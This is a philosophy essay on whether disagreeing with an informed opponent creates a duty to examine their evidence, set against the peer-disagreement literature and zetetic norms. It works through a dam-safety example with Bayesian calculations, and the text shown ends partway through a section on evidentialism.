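# Does Disagreement Oblige You to Examine Your Opponents' Evidence?

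## Two things a disagreement can tell you: what to believe and what to look into

The epistemology of disagreement asks how a person should respond on finding that someone else, apparently just as fit to judge, has come to a different conclusion. Most of what philosophers have written on it since the mid-2000s concerns belief, specifically whether you should lose confidence in your opinion and how much. But a disagreement may also give you a reason to find out more, in particular by looking at the evidence that persuaded the other side. Whether that reason ever amounts to a duty is a newer and less settled question.

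Suppose two competent engineers, Anna and Ben, must each judge whether an old earth dam would hold with its reservoir full. Anna has read the monitoring file, which contains twenty years of water-pressure readings from inside the embankment. Ben has read the construction file, which contains drill logs and photographs of the foundation. Neither has opened the other's file. Anna puts the probability that the dam would hold at 0.8, and Ben at 0.2. They then compare these estimates.

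Ben's figure gives Anna some reason to be less sure of herself, because he knows his trade and something he has read has left him worried. The *evidential import* of a disagreement is what it gives you reason to believe, or to believe less firmly. The meeting also gives Anna a reason to ask for the construction file. The *zetetic import* of a disagreement, from a Greek verb for seeking, is what it gives you reason to investigate.

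Usually a disagreement has both, but either can occur alone. Imagine that Anna hears of Ben's opinion only years later, when the dam has gone, the construction file has burned and Ben has died. A competent man who had read papers she never saw thought the dam unsafe, so she should be less confident than she was that it would have held. There is nothing left for her to look into. Or imagine that Ben works for a group of objectors who pay him to say "unsafe" whatever he finds. Anna knows this, so his saying it tells her nothing about the dam and her 0.8 can stay where it is. In passing, though, he mentions the construction file, which she had not known to exist and which for all she can tell might point either way. Now she has a good reason to read it and no reason yet to change her mind. (Some philosophers think that merely knowing of an unread file should weaken her belief, in which case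 this example is less pure than it looks.)

### Peers, and evidence about your own judgement

The literature has concentrated on disagreements with an *epistemic peer*. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, by Kelly, gives a definition that others have adopted. Two people are peers on a question if and only if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. The standard is loose, as "the same height" is, and Kelly allows that no two people would meet it on a strict enough measure. Concentrating on peers sets aside the easy cases. If Ben had skimmed his papers after a bad night, Anna could discount his opinion, and if he were the better engineer with the fuller file, she should defer to him. She can't do either as readily when he is her peer.

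Pressure readings and drill logs are *first-order evidence* because they bear on the disputed question itself. A peer's opinion is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on whether you have judged the first-order evidence well. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, illustrates higher-order evidence with a case without an opponent. A reliable doctor works out the dose of a medicine, then learns that she had earlier swallowed a drug that causes 99 per cent of those who take it to make mistakes in such calculations. Although this news isn't about the patient or the medicine, she cannot rationally remain as confident in the dose, even if she is in the unaffected 1 per cent. On Christensen's account, a peer's dissent has the same sort of force. You always knew that you could have made a mistake, and the dissent makes it more probable that you did.

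*Conciliationism* is the view that disagreement with a peer requires you to move towards the peer's opinion. Christensen's argument for it starts with a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times before, and have been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is more tired than usual or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks that each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1). His verdict rests on the rule that you must assess the possible explanations of a disagreement independently of your own reasoning on the disputed point, and move towards your friend to the extent that your own error would explain the disagreement as well as hers would. Under this rule, you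 can't reason that "the share is $43, she says $45, so she has slipped". You can still dismiss a friend who announces $450, more than the whole bill, because checking a share against the bill is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and you have no reason to think that she has made such a reliable check.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a version he calls the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. He argues that the alternative leads to an absurdity. If you could favour your own answer each time you and a peer differed, you could conclude after enough disagreements that your peer had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge, with no evidence except the disagreements themselves.

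Kelly defends the opposing *steadfast view*, that you may keep your opinion after a peer disagrees, provided you judged the evidence correctly. Suppose you and a peer have the same evidence, E, which supports some hypothesis. You accept the hypothesis because of E, but your peer misreads E and rejects the hypothesis. Once you learn of the disagreement, your total evidence consists of E and the two opinions based on it. If the opinions carry equal weight, they cancel out, and E still supports the hypothesis. Kelly also suspects that anyone who counts a peer's opinion in addition to shared evidence may be counting that evidence twice. Similarly, an insurer has reason to charge teenagers more because teenagers as a group drive recklessly, but if it knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would learn nothing more from his age.

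Christensen replies that if only the original evidence mattered, a diner who calculated $43 could stick with that answer even after seventeen expert calculators all got $45. Nobody would call that reasonable, he argues, even if $43 turned out to be right. This is a strong reply to anyone who gives other people's opinions no weight, but a weaker one to the argument from cancellation, in which one opinion offsets another and the shared evidence tips the balance. Philosophers have not settled whether higher-order evidence should change first-order beliefs at all, but *More hope for conciliationism* argues that if it should, the conciliatory view probably follows.

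### Cases in which both sides have already read everything

Anna and Ben do not fit this debate well, because the standard cases give both parties the same evidence. The diners look at the same bill. Christensen's two weather forecasters study the same data with the same models, yet one puts the chance of rain at 55 per cent and the other at 45. Kelly begins *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* by stipulating that no relevant consideration is available to only one party. If two people have the same evidence and it supports only one answer, their disagreement shows that at least one of them has mishandled it, and the stipulation lets philosophers study the effect of that discovery by itself. But it also means that neither side has any of its opponent's evidence left to examine.

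Without the stipulation, the two camps largely agree about what Anna should believe. Christensen considers two pollsters who question different but comparable samples and get conflicting results. He thinks each should move towards the other's result, and should still move substantially if the other's sample was a little smaller. Kelly accepts that another person's belief can serve as a proxy for evidence you lack, and that you should then give it considerable weight. He doubts only that the proxy keeps its value once you have the evidence yourself. So both would have Anna come down from 0.8 before she reads any of Ben's file. On whether she should then read it, Kelly notes in one sentence that disagreement can draw your attention to evidence you had missed, then returns to cases in which everyone has the same evidence.

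Leaving this out would matter less if those cases were common, but King (2012), in *Disagreement*, argues that they are very rare. What he calls an acknowledged peer disagreement requires that two people really disagree about the same proposition, have the same relevant evidence, are equally disposed to respond to it well, and have good reason to think that all of this is so. Requiring identical evidence is enough to exclude most real disputes. King begins with a narrow notion of evidence that counts only arguments a person can put into words, which ought to make sharing easy. Even so, two specialists with similar training who have argued at conferences and by letter for years will typically know overlapping but not identical sets of arguments. To make the sets identical, he has to imagine two philosophers who read the same books and articles, attend the same conferences and log their hours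 of study until the logs match. Sharing is harder still on broader notions of evidence, which include perceptions and intuitions, because describing an experience to someone does not give them that experience.

Matheson, in *Disagreement*, goes further and writes that the only peer he has ever met is himself. But he loosens the definition so that peers may have different evidence if it is equally good. He borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which two people look across a college lawn and one sees the dean standing there while the other sees nobody. Each has good reason to trust his own eyes, and neither can see what the other sees. Matheson thinks philosophers can still learn about everyday disputes from idealised ones by removing the idealisations one at a time and asking how much less, or more, a person should then concede.

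The scarcity of peers does not show that your opinions are secure, as King himself warns. In many disputes it is unclear whether you have better evidence than the people who disagree with you, and he thinks this is enough to call your belief into question. King is concerned with what you may believe. But you can often reduce a doubt about who has the better evidence by looking at the evidence, which you can't do as easily with a doubt about who is cleverer.

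### What a stated credence leaves out

A small calculation shows why Ben's figure is a poor substitute for his evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben both start with a credence of 0.5 that the dam is safe, or even odds. Anna's file favours "safe" 4 to 1, meaning that its contents are four times as likely if the dam is safe as if it is unsafe. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies her starting odds by that ratio, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or a credence of 0.8. Ben's file favours "unsafe" 4 to 1, so the same rule takes him to 0.2, and neither of them has made a mistake.

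What would they believe if they put their files together? Suppose first that the files are independent, in the sense that once you knew whether the dam was safe, the contents of one would tell you nothing more about the contents of the other. Then the ratios simply multiply:

1 × 4 × 1/4 = 1

The odds are even again, so the pooled credence is 0.5. Matheson recommends the same figure for two peers who start at 0.8 and 0.2 and split the difference, but his peers have the same evidence, and at least one of them has misread it.

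Now change one detail. Each file, it turns out, contains a copy of the same inspection report, and the report favours "safe" 2 to 1. Anna's 4 to 1 is then made up of 2 to 1 from the report and 2 to 1 from papers that only she has read. Ben reached 4 to 1 against the dam in spite of the report, so the papers that only he has read must count 8 to 1 against it. If they pool everything and count the report once,

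2 × 2 × 1/8 = 1/2

which means odds of 1 to 2 and a credence of 1/3. In general, when both start from even odds, the pooled odds are Anna's odds times Ben's odds, divided by the strength of whatever they share. Other divisions of the evidence give other answers.

| Evidence they share | Only Anna has | Only Ben has | Pooled credence in "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 for | 4 to 1 against | 0.5 |
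| 2 to 1 for | 2 to 1 for | 8 to 1 against | 1/3 |
| 4 to 1 for | Nothing | 16 to 1 against | 0.2 |
| 4 to 1 against | 16 to 1 for | Nothing | 0.8 |

On every row Anna says 0.8 and Ben says 0.2. On the third row Ben has read everything Anna has and more, so she should adopt his figure. On the fourth she has read everything he has, so she should keep her own. Meeting halfway would be right only on the first of the four rows. Anna can't tell from the two numbers which row she is on, so she has to ask Ben what his evidence is.

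But Anna may not have to read Ben's file. To divide out the shared part, she only needs to know which of her own papers are also in it, and a list of contents would show that. If she trusts him to have weighed the rest correctly, she can use his number for it. She needs to see the drill logs if she doubts his reading of them, doubts that he began from even odds, or suspects that somebody chose what went into the file. Such doubts are common in real disputes. Real evidence also comes without ratios attached, and two files that look independent may both rely on the work of one careless surveyor. The arithmetic therefore makes a firm case for asking what evidence moved your opponent, but the case for studying that evidence yourself depends on how much you trust your opponent's assessment of it.

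### Norms of belief and norms of inquiry

This use of "zetetic", and the contrast with "epistemic", come from Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*. Epistemologists have mostly studied norms of belief, and a typical one permits you to judge that something is true if you have excellent evidence for it. Friedman compares these with norms of inquiry, which she calls zetetic norms and which tell people how to find things out. She argues that the two are in tension. She imagines wanting to know how many windows the Chrysler Building in Manhattan has, and standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count them. During that hour she could learn a vast amount from the street around her and infer a vast amount from what she already knows. The norms of belief permit her to do all of this, but she must do almost none of it to get the count right.

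Friedman calls the norm that requires her to keep counting the zetetic instrumental principle: if you want to figure out the answer to a question, you ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. Friedman regards this as an epistemic norm, not merely practical advice, so she thinks the conflict lies within epistemology.

A norm of belief of the kind just described determines what Anna may conclude from the evidence she already has, which is the monitoring file and Ben's 0.2. The zetetic principle can require her to get the construction file, but only if she wants to know the answer and the file is a necessary means of finding it. The file may not be necessary if a fresh inspection of the dam would answer the question just as well. Friedman makes the "ought" conditional on wanting to know, and asks her readers to think of cases in which the inquirer already has excellent reason to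 pursue the question. The principle therefore requires nothing of an engineer who considers the matter closed, whoever disagrees with her. Anyone who thinks the disagreement itself obliges her to reopen it and double-check needs a further argument. As in the window-counter's case, if Anna is in the middle of another urgent inquiry, the principle may require her to leave Ben's file alone until she has finished.

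Pharr (2024), in *The distinctly zetetic significance of disagreement*, applies the contrast directly to disputes. In his account, much depends on what the parties are trying to achieve. Two museum visitors who disagree about whether to look at Monet or Manet can go to separate rooms and lose nothing. But if two people are trying to agree on how likely tornadoes are in some area, one must concede or both must check their work. When the parties are equals as inquirers, Pharr holds that the right response depends on the stage their inquiry has reached and on how the evidence each can share compares with the other's.

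The question of whether Anna has a duty to read Ben's file still has several parts. The duty might be epistemic, in which case she would be at fault as a thinker if she didn't read it. It might be practical, based on the risk to the houses below the dam. It might be moral, like the duty of Christensen's drugged doctor to have her dose checked before she hands over the prescription. Christensen traces that duty to the fact that she cannot rationally be confident in the dose. The duty also might not be Anna's, since the authority that owns the dam could send a third engineer to read both files. Šešelja (2026), in *Scientific Disagreements*, holds that individual scientists have a duty to stay in "critical correspondence" with opponents whose position may be rational, but her example of neglect involves a whole community. Many North American earth scientists dismissed and even ridiculed the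 theory of continental drift, and research on it largely lapsed for thirty years before the theory returned in the 1960s as plate tectonics.

Anna might have to examine the list of Ben's papers, the papers themselves, or the way he reasoned from them. Some of what moves him may be a feel for bad foundations that he can describe but not pass on, and some of the papers may have reached him because somebody wanted the dam condemned. She would also need to know when she could stop, since spending an afternoon with the drill logs is far less demanding than spending a year checking every borehole. The full question is whether you have a duty to examine the evidence that moved an informed opponent, including evidence that may be biased, and if so, how much examination is enough. That duty could be epistemic, practical or moral, and it could be yours alone or one that a group can fulfil for you.

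## The view that disagreement creates a duty to inquire

Friedman's zetetic principle applies only to people who want to know the answer, so anyone who thinks that Anna must read Ben's file has to explain why she must read it even if she isn't curious. Several philosophers hold that you can have a duty to inquire further regardless of what you want, because you have grounds to suspect a mistake or simply because you have taken a position. Their arguments provide much of the case for a duty to examine the other side's evidence, but completing it requires a premise that they do not supply.

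### From a doubtful sum to a duty to check

Palmira's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* begins with a case much like Christensen's drugged doctor. Andrea adds up the cost of her dinner in her head. She remembers every price perfectly and gets $45. A trustworthy source then tells her that she has taken a pill that very probably impairs people's arithmetic without their noticing. In fact the pill has had no effect, and $45 is right.

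It seems wrong for Andrea to shrug and go on believing $45. On the usual explanation, which Christensen shares, the news undermines her belief directly, and whether she then reaches for a calculator is a separate question. Palmira argues instead that the news first obliges her to double-check, and that it is wrong for her to keep her belief because she has this obligation. He holds that whenever you have evidence on a question, and then get strong enough evidence that you have misjudged it, you ought to double-check the answer. He mentions only in passing that a peer's disagreement is a typical source of such self-doubt.

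He defends the principle by appealing to what normally happens. He takes the aim of inquiry to be knowledge, and holds that a way of inquiring is rational if it reliably leads to knowledge in normal conditions. Pills normally work, and one that failed would need explaining. So whether people who hear such news should check depends on the cases in which the pill has worked and the bill is really, say, $43. In those cases, only the people who check discover their mistake. Andrea should therefore check, even though she would find nothing wrong.

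The rest of the argument moves from inquiry to belief. In outline it runs:

1. Andrea ought to double-check whether the bill is $45.
2. If she ought to double-check this, she ought not to treat the question as settled.
3. If she may keep her belief that the bill is $45, she may treat the question as settled.
4. So she may not keep her belief.

Palmira uses "treating a question as settled" to mean not inquiring into it further, so that you refuse more evidence and spend no more time on it. This makes the second premise nearly trivial. He supports the third premise, his bridge principle, with the example of a man who doesn't care about football. A reliable friend tells the man that Liverpool has beaten Real Madrid. He believes it, avoids the highlights and changes the radio station when the game comes up. He has done nothing epistemically wrong, which suggests that someone who is entitled to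 a belief has no duty to inquire further into it. An apparent counterexample is a secret service with credible intelligence that another country will launch a nuclear attack on the capital. It may reasonably believe the report, but it should still investigate further. Palmira replies that this duty is practical, while his principle concerns only epistemic duties and permissions.

The conclusion about belief depends on the bridge principle, but the case for a duty to inquire rests entirely on the first premise, because the later steps assume that duty. That case therefore depends on whether Andrea must check and whether her position resembles that of a person with an opponent. Palmira accepts that someone could grant the duty and reject the bridge principle.

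### Why we trust people less when they don't look

The argument from reliability does not quite establish an epistemic duty, because people have no epistemic duty to do many of the things that make them more reliable. Eating a sandwich, for example, might improve Andrea's arithmetic. Palmira answers that inquirers don't recognise eating as a way of gathering or assessing evidence. He also appeals to blame. Suppose Andrea does nothing about the pill, although she has her phone with her and the waiter is on his way over. Her friend John says that he no longer trusts her judgement on the bill. His complaint seems fair, and it concerns her as a thinker, since she has wronged nobody.

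In *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, Flores and Woodard (2023) build a general argument on reactions of this kind. They argue against evidentialists, who hold that a belief's justification depends entirely on the believer's evidence. Evidentialists usually treat whether to get more evidence as a moral or prudential question. Kelly, whom Flores and Woodard quote, similarly holds that reasons to gather evidence and run experiments are instrumental. Flores and Woodard reply that if we have a legitimate practice of criticising people epistemically for how they do something, we have reason to think that epistemic norms apply to doing it. They argue that we do have such a practice for gathering evidence.

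On their account, epistemic criticism typically means trusting someone less as a source. It differs from blaming a friend for lying to you, which you may do without thinking him any worse at forming beliefs. Such criticism is legitimate if it serves true belief or some other epistemic good, which rules out habitually discounting what women say. In one of their examples, Gabe announces that finance has 10 per cent fewer jobs than last year. He read this in an old magazine at his therapist's office and assumed the issue was current. In another, Larry, a chemistry student, thinks that electrons circle the nucleus like marbles on a track because he looked at the diagrams in his textbook and skipped the text that corrects them. Both may have believed what the evidence they had taken in supported, but you would still rely on them less once you knew how they had come by it.

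An evidentialist can say that Larry misjudged evidence he already had, since a chemistry student should know that diagrams simplify. Flores and Woodard answer that we can imagine versions of their cases in which the person has no such warning, and that even when the belief is unjustified, we also criticise the failure to look. This reply works less well for Anna, who has had a warning from Ben. An evidentialist can say that she should lower her credence accordingly and need not do more. If she did so and never opened the file, most people who needed an opinion on the dam would still trust hers less, but they might be blaming her as an engineer, whose job is to find out. Flores and Woodard anticipate this confusion and give Gabe no job that requires him to research employment figures, which makes his case better evidence for an epistemic norm than Anna's.

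Their argument provides what the zetetic principle lacked. They think merely taking a view on a question may give you a duty to gather some evidence on it, whether or not it interests you. But they offer the practice of blame only as a sign that norms exist, and leave open exactly what those norms require. They also expect more evidence to bring people closer to the truth mainly where disinformation campaigns have not distorted the available evidence.

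### What disagreement does inside an inquiry

Pharr's account of disagreement begins by separating three kinds of norm. Epistemic norms concern goods such as knowledge and justified belief. Erotetic norms concern asking and answering any question for any purpose. For example, a museum visitor who tosses a coin to decide whether to grant a painting aesthetic value has asked a question and got an answer, but she wasn't trying to learn anything. Zetetic norms, in Pharr's scheme, are the overlap of the other two and apply to inquiries that aim at knowledge or something like it.

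Pharr distinguishes two aims that such inquiries can have. Someone looking for her keys has a possession aim. She wants only to be right about where they are, so a reliable memory is enough even if she can't show that it is reliable. Physicists who ask whether the Higgs boson exists also have a vindication aim, because they want to be able to demonstrate the answer to people who doubt it. If you have only a possession aim, how a disagreement matters depends on who is right in the ordinary debate between conciliationists and steadfast philosophers. If you also have a vindication aim, you can't claim to have made the better case while an equal remains unpersuaded for reasons you haven't addressed. You should suspend judgement about which of you has made the better case and try to find out, even if you may go on believing your own answer in the meantime.

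Pharr develops this view from an example by the philosopher Sonia Roca-Royes. Nell and Dell are colleagues who respect each other, pool their reasons on some question and then reach opposite conclusions, apparently from the same evidence. Roca-Royes thinks they should suspect that they haven't disclosed everything that led them to their conclusions. She thinks they may keep their beliefs but should disclose their reasons more fully. Pharr extends her treatment to other ways the evidence of two equals might compare.

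| What the two have put on the table | May each keep the answer for now? | What they should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence, with some still undisclosed | Yes | Disclose the rest |
| The same evidence, which they weigh differently | Yes | Argue about the weights |
| All their evidence, which differs and is not enough to decide between them | Yes | Look for new evidence |
| All their evidence, which differs and is equally persuasive on each side | No | Look for new evidence |
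| All their evidence, which is identical, and they are unsure what it supports | No | Study what it supports |

Anna and Ben are in the first row. Pharr would have them exchange files, which is pointless unless each reads the other's, so his account comes much closer than Palmira's to a duty to examine an opponent's evidence. It is also more conditional, because he assumes that the parties are equals, have enough time and money, and want an answer they can defend to others. That last condition holds for an engineer who must sign a safety certificate, but not for a householder below the dam who only wants to know whether to move out.

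Pharr exempts from the duty to inquire people who are better placed than their opponents to judge the question. In his example, Jack, an amateur archaeologist, disagrees with Jill, a specialist on a dig team, about how prehistoric people built the Ring of Brodgar, a stone circle in Orkney. Pharr thinks Jack should defer and Jill may keep her view. But by then they have shared their evidence, and both can see that hers is fuller and more persuasive. The example therefore doesn't support someone who claims to be the better judge in order to avoid hearing the other side's evidence, because she has skipped that comparison.

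### Can you inquire into what you already believe?

Pharr and Palmira cannot both be right about what Nell may believe. Under Palmira's bridge principle, Nell has no right to keep her answer if she has an epistemic duty to inquire further into the question. In three rows of the table, she has both the duty and the right. It might help reconcile the two views to say that she is inquiring into something else, such as what her full evidence is, but in the third row she looks for new evidence on the original question.

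This stems from a doubt about whether you can inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, describes rechecking as a cycle. You turn off the stove and consider the matter settled, but on the way out you start to wonder, so you reopen the question, look at the dial and settle it again. She argues that you suspend judgement while the question is open. Genuine inquiry involves an attitude such as curiosity or wondering, and something is badly wrong with saying that you know who won the 2016 presidential election but are curious to learn who won. If she is right, a duty to inquire includes a duty to stop believing for a while, and a person with an excellent claim to her belief could object that no one may ask this of her.

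Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that you can know something and rationally check it at the same time. People check what they know in order to be certain, to know that they know it, or to make their confidence harder to shake. A student who solves an equation and gets x = 15 puts 15 back into the equation to confirm it. It sounds normal to say that you know you bought the tickets but are double-checking to be sure. Inquiry requires you to be open to finding that you were wrong, and in her view a believer can be. She adds that her opponents have to accept the odd result that a well-prepared student who finishes an exam early and checks her answers temporarily loses knowledge that a less prepared classmate keeps merely because he ran out of time to check.

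Woodard's examples are persuasive, though a defender of Friedman could say that people who talk this way are wavering between two states of mind. There may also be a psychological reason why checking seems to threaten knowledge. *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* discusses Guido Melchior's argument that we tend to think we don't know something while we are trying to check it. This tendency does not show that we have stopped knowing it.

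The objection does little to weaken the duty. Friedman says that even if the doctors know they must amputate your right arm, you would hope that they check the chart first. So on her view, someone who knows the answer may still reopen the question, as long as she does not regard it as settled while she looks. Anna, with a credence of 0.8, probably does not regard it as settled. The dispute matters more to people who are fully convinced. If Woodard is right, they can study an opponent's evidence without pretending to have doubts.

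### Rechecking your own work and reading theirs

None of the checks that Palmira describes involves an opponent's evidence. Andrea can check the bill directly, by using a calculator or asking the manager. She can also check it indirectly, by getting tested for the pill's effects or finding out whether the person who told her about it is reliable. Any of these can discharge the duty. By the same standard, Anna could go through her pressure readings again or ask around about Ben's record. If he turned out to be wrong about most dams, she would have answered the doubt he raised without opening his file.

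It is not even clear that Palmira's principle applies to her. It comes into play when you get evidence that you have misjudged your own evidence. Ben has never seen the monitoring file, so his 0.2 is only weak evidence about how well she read it. A little arithmetic shows how weak. Suppose that each file independently points the right way four times in five, which fits the 4 to 1 ratios used earlier. Suppose also that each engineer misreads a file one time in ten, and then reports the opposite of what it supports. The two files point in opposite directions with probability

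2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

and in the same direction with probability 0.68. The engineers disagree if the files conflict and neither or both of them misread, or if the files agree and exactly one of them misreads:

(0.32 × 0.82) + (0.68 × 0.18) ≈ 0.385

In most of these disagreements, neither engineer has made a mistake. The probability that the files conflict and both engineers read them correctly is 0.32 × 0.81, or about 0.26, which is two thirds of the total probability of disagreement. Anna has misread her file in only about one disagreement in six. If they had disagreed after reading the same file, the chance that Anna had misread it would be one in two.

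Rechecking your own reasoning is a sensible response when you and your opponent have the same evidence, as the diners do with their bill. When you have different evidence, as people in real disputes usually do, you will probably find no mistake and come away more confident than you should be. If Anna's answer is wrong, the reason is more likely to be evidence she hasn't read than a mistake in her reasoning.

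The argument therefore needs two additions to get from a duty to double-check to a duty to read Ben's file. The first widens Palmira's principle so that the duty arises whenever you have strong evidence that your answer may be wrong, whether because you misjudged your evidence or because you lacked some. His reasons seem to allow this, since in either case people who check will catch errors that others miss. The second, more substantial addition is that the evidence that persuaded your opponent must be the most likely place to find out what is wrong with your answer, and that no other check you could reasonably make is as good.

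One of Woodard's examples gives some support to this second premise. Biologists had established with light microscopes that blood platelets contain structures called dense bodies. Carla's team knows this but looks again with an electron microscope, which works by a different physical process and so is unlikely to repeat an error made with a light microscope. Drill logs and pressure readings are likewise subject to different errors. Ben has also done some of Anna's searching for her by picking out, from all the papers she might have read about the dam, some that a competent engineer found alarming.

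The premise holds up well on the original facts of the dam case. Anna has something to learn from the construction file whether or not Ben read it correctly. If he did, her credence should fall to 0.5. If he misread it, and it really favours "safe" 4 to 1, her odds rise to 16 to 1 and her credence to about 0.94. But small changes to the facts can defeat the premise. If Ben's file contains only papers that she has already read, her best check is to reread them and compare her reasoning with his. If drilling a new borehole would take no more effort than an afternoon with the drill logs and would reveal more about the foundation, she could double-check thoroughly without examining Ben's evidence. And if somebody had filled the file with whatever looked worst, she could not tell how useful it would be to examine until she knew how that person had chosen its contents.

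The premise is therefore a factual claim about each dispute, and it is true only if the person who disagrees with you is well informed. It is most plausible when the two sides have read different things and one can easily show the other its evidence.

Palmira's account raises a further difficulty. He holds that what counts as gathering evidence in a field depends on what its community regards as standard practice. Scientists, for example, run experiments, and mathematicians construct proofs. But a community might regard its opponents' writings as outside its subject, and its members could then meet the standard without reading them. To rule this out, a defender of the duty would have to judge a community's practices by how well they lead to the truth. Flores and Woodard similarly count a practice of criticism as legitimate only if it serves epistemic goods.

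### Whether the checking ever ends

If every doubt obliges you to check again, it seems you might never finish. Palmira considers a version of Andrea's evening in which fifty independent and trustworthy people tell her, one after another, about the pill. His principle apparently requires her to recheck the bill fifty times. Friedman's stove-checker looks at the dial, feels the burner, telephones a neighbour and then worries whether the neighbour is trustworthy. This wastes time, and Friedman thinks it is also an epistemic failing, even when each check improves the evidence. Friedman's explanation, as Palmira summarises it, is that the evidence eventually becomes so strong that it is irrational to keep the question open.

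Palmira replies that Andrea's duty eventually ends on its own. Each time she checks and gets $45 again, she gains evidence that she is reliable about the bill. That evidence gradually offsets the testimony about the pill, until another warning is too weak to require anything of her. He contrasts her with Fran, an example from Woodard's earlier work. Fran goes back and forth all month over whether the aviator Amelia Earhart died in a plane crash or in Japanese captivity, without learning anything new. Her changes of mind are evidence that she is unreliable on the question, whereas Andrea keeps getting the same result.

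This is a good answer to a recurring doubt about the same calculation, but it does not apply to opponents who bring new evidence. Suppose Anna reads the construction file and still thinks the dam is sound, and a third engineer then brings a seismic survey. She can infer very little about the survey from her success with the drill logs. If a fourth and a fifth engineer mostly rely on papers she has already read, she has less and less to look into and can reasonably stop. If each brings a substantial new body of evidence, she has not finished investigating the dam, and it is hardly an objection to the duty that it requires her to continue.

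She may still run out of time. Palmira accepts that practical considerations can outweigh the epistemic duty. If Andrea is late to meet a friend at the airport whom she hasn't seen for two years, she should leave the bill unchecked and go. But he maintains that a person who has no time to check still has an epistemic duty to do so. He answers the complaint that most of us would then be failing in our duties most of the time by saying that living a correct epistemic life isn't easy. His position is consistent, but Anna often cannot work out from the duty itself when to stop, and has to decide that from whatever else she ought to be doing.

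Flores and Woodard suggest in reply that duties to gather evidence may be imperfect duties, like the duty to give to charity, which leave you some choice about how to fulfil them. Such a duty demands a reasonable amount of looking, and other demands can override it. This freedom makes the duty less burdensome, but it also weakens the duty's connection to the opponent's evidence. Anna could fulfil it by spending the afternoon collecting new pressure readings instead of reading Ben's file.

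That freedom has limits. Larry would still deserve criticism if he read a different chapter, because the correction he needed was printed beside the picture he was looking at. Similarly, Anna has little room for choice if Ben is holding out the construction file to her and she has no better way to learn about the foundation. The case for requiring her to look is strong there because the file is relevant and takes almost no effort to read. The case weakens as the file becomes harder to get, and how much trouble she should then take depends partly on how many people live below the dam.

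## The view that inquiry is optional and depends on practical stakes

On a rival view, which Falbo argues for in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, epistemic norms never require anyone to inquire or to perform any other action. Inquiry is something people do on purpose, by gathering evidence or thinking over what they have, and whether you should do it depends on what you want and what you owe to others. The number of people living below the dam therefore matters much more on this view. If Falbo is right, Anna may have to become less confident when Ben disagrees with her, but she commits no epistemic fault by not opening his file.

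### Disagreements that nobody needs to settle

Falbo's cases build on Christensen's restaurant bill example. In her version, you calculate that you and your friend Frankie each owe $32. Frankie, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $37. Your answer happens to be right. Palmira holds that you ought to double-check, and that this is why you must not go on believing that each share is $32.

Now suppose that the chef's flambé sets the restaurant on fire. You and Frankie get out unharmed, but the bill burns and nobody will ask you to pay. Falbo thinks that you have no obligation to check the sum, since the answer no longer matters, but that you would still be unjustified in believing that you owed $32. So a duty to check can't be what makes the belief unjustified. She thinks Palmira has the explanation backwards, because Frankie's dissent first removes your justification and then, if you need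 the answer, you check. Palmira could reply that you still have the duty after the fire but that other considerations outweigh it. But even if you have nothing better to do while you wait on the pavement, it is hard to believe that you ought to check a sum that nobody will pay.

Falbo uses a case called High Roller to answer Palmira's argument from blame, which relies on our losing trust in people who refuse to check. Your billionaire friend Taylor takes you to dinner, and you have agreed to cover the 20 per cent tip. You calculate $87 and Taylor, who is as good at arithmetic as you are, gets $91. Taylor says that she isn't sure, that it doesn't matter and that dinner is her treat. You both suspend judgement, and she adds a $400 tip. It would be absurd to tell her that you no longer trust her because she won't redo the sum. Falbo grants that you could fairly distrust Frankie if he insisted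 on $37 and refused to check. But Frankie could have escaped that criticism by giving up his belief, so it doesn't support a separate duty to check.

Falbo uses a case adapted from Elga to show that you can be required to suspend judgement when inquiry would do no good. A pilot, Amelia, calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then sees from her altimeter that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, which impairs people's reasoning while leaving them sure of their judgements. She should suspend judgement and land somewhere closer. Redoing the calculation would be irrational because her reasoning may still be impaired. The case is less decisive than High Roller, since Amelia could find a portable oxygen supply, recover and then recalculate. Palmira also counts indirect checks as inquiry, such as testing whether the pill has affected you, so he could say that Amelia should find out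 whether she is hypoxic.

Falbo's last case involves no inquiry. Thomas sees a dog run past in the park and takes it for a Siberian husky. On the drive home his friend Sam, who is equally good at recognising breeds, mentions the Alaskan malamute they saw. Thomas shrugs, suspends judgement and thinks no more about it. Falbo directs this case mainly at the philosopher Julia Staffel, who holds that a reason to doubt your reasoning turns your settled conclusion back into a provisional one, the kind people hold while they are still thinking. But Thomas formed his belief just by seeing the dog, and he doesn't intend to think about it further. Staffel cannot easily treat such suspended judgement as settled either, because she holds that a settled attitude must fit the first-order evidence. Amelia's suspended judgement doesn't fit her first-order evidence, because her calculations were correct. Staffel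 allows, in a footnote, that people have reason to reconsider only if they still care about the answer.

These cases make it hard to maintain that every disagreement obliges you to inquire. But everyone in them who behaves well gives up a belief easily. People in serious disputes are usually more attached to their opinions, and some, like an engineer who has to advise on a dam, can't leave the question unresolved.

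### Evidentialism about gathering evidence

Falbo is reviving an older position. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that an attitude towards a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement) is epistemically justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. For example, we should all suspend judgement on whether the number of ducks in existence is even, since our evidence makes odd and even equally likely, but we don't have to go and count them. On this definition, justification also doesn't depend on how people got their evidence.

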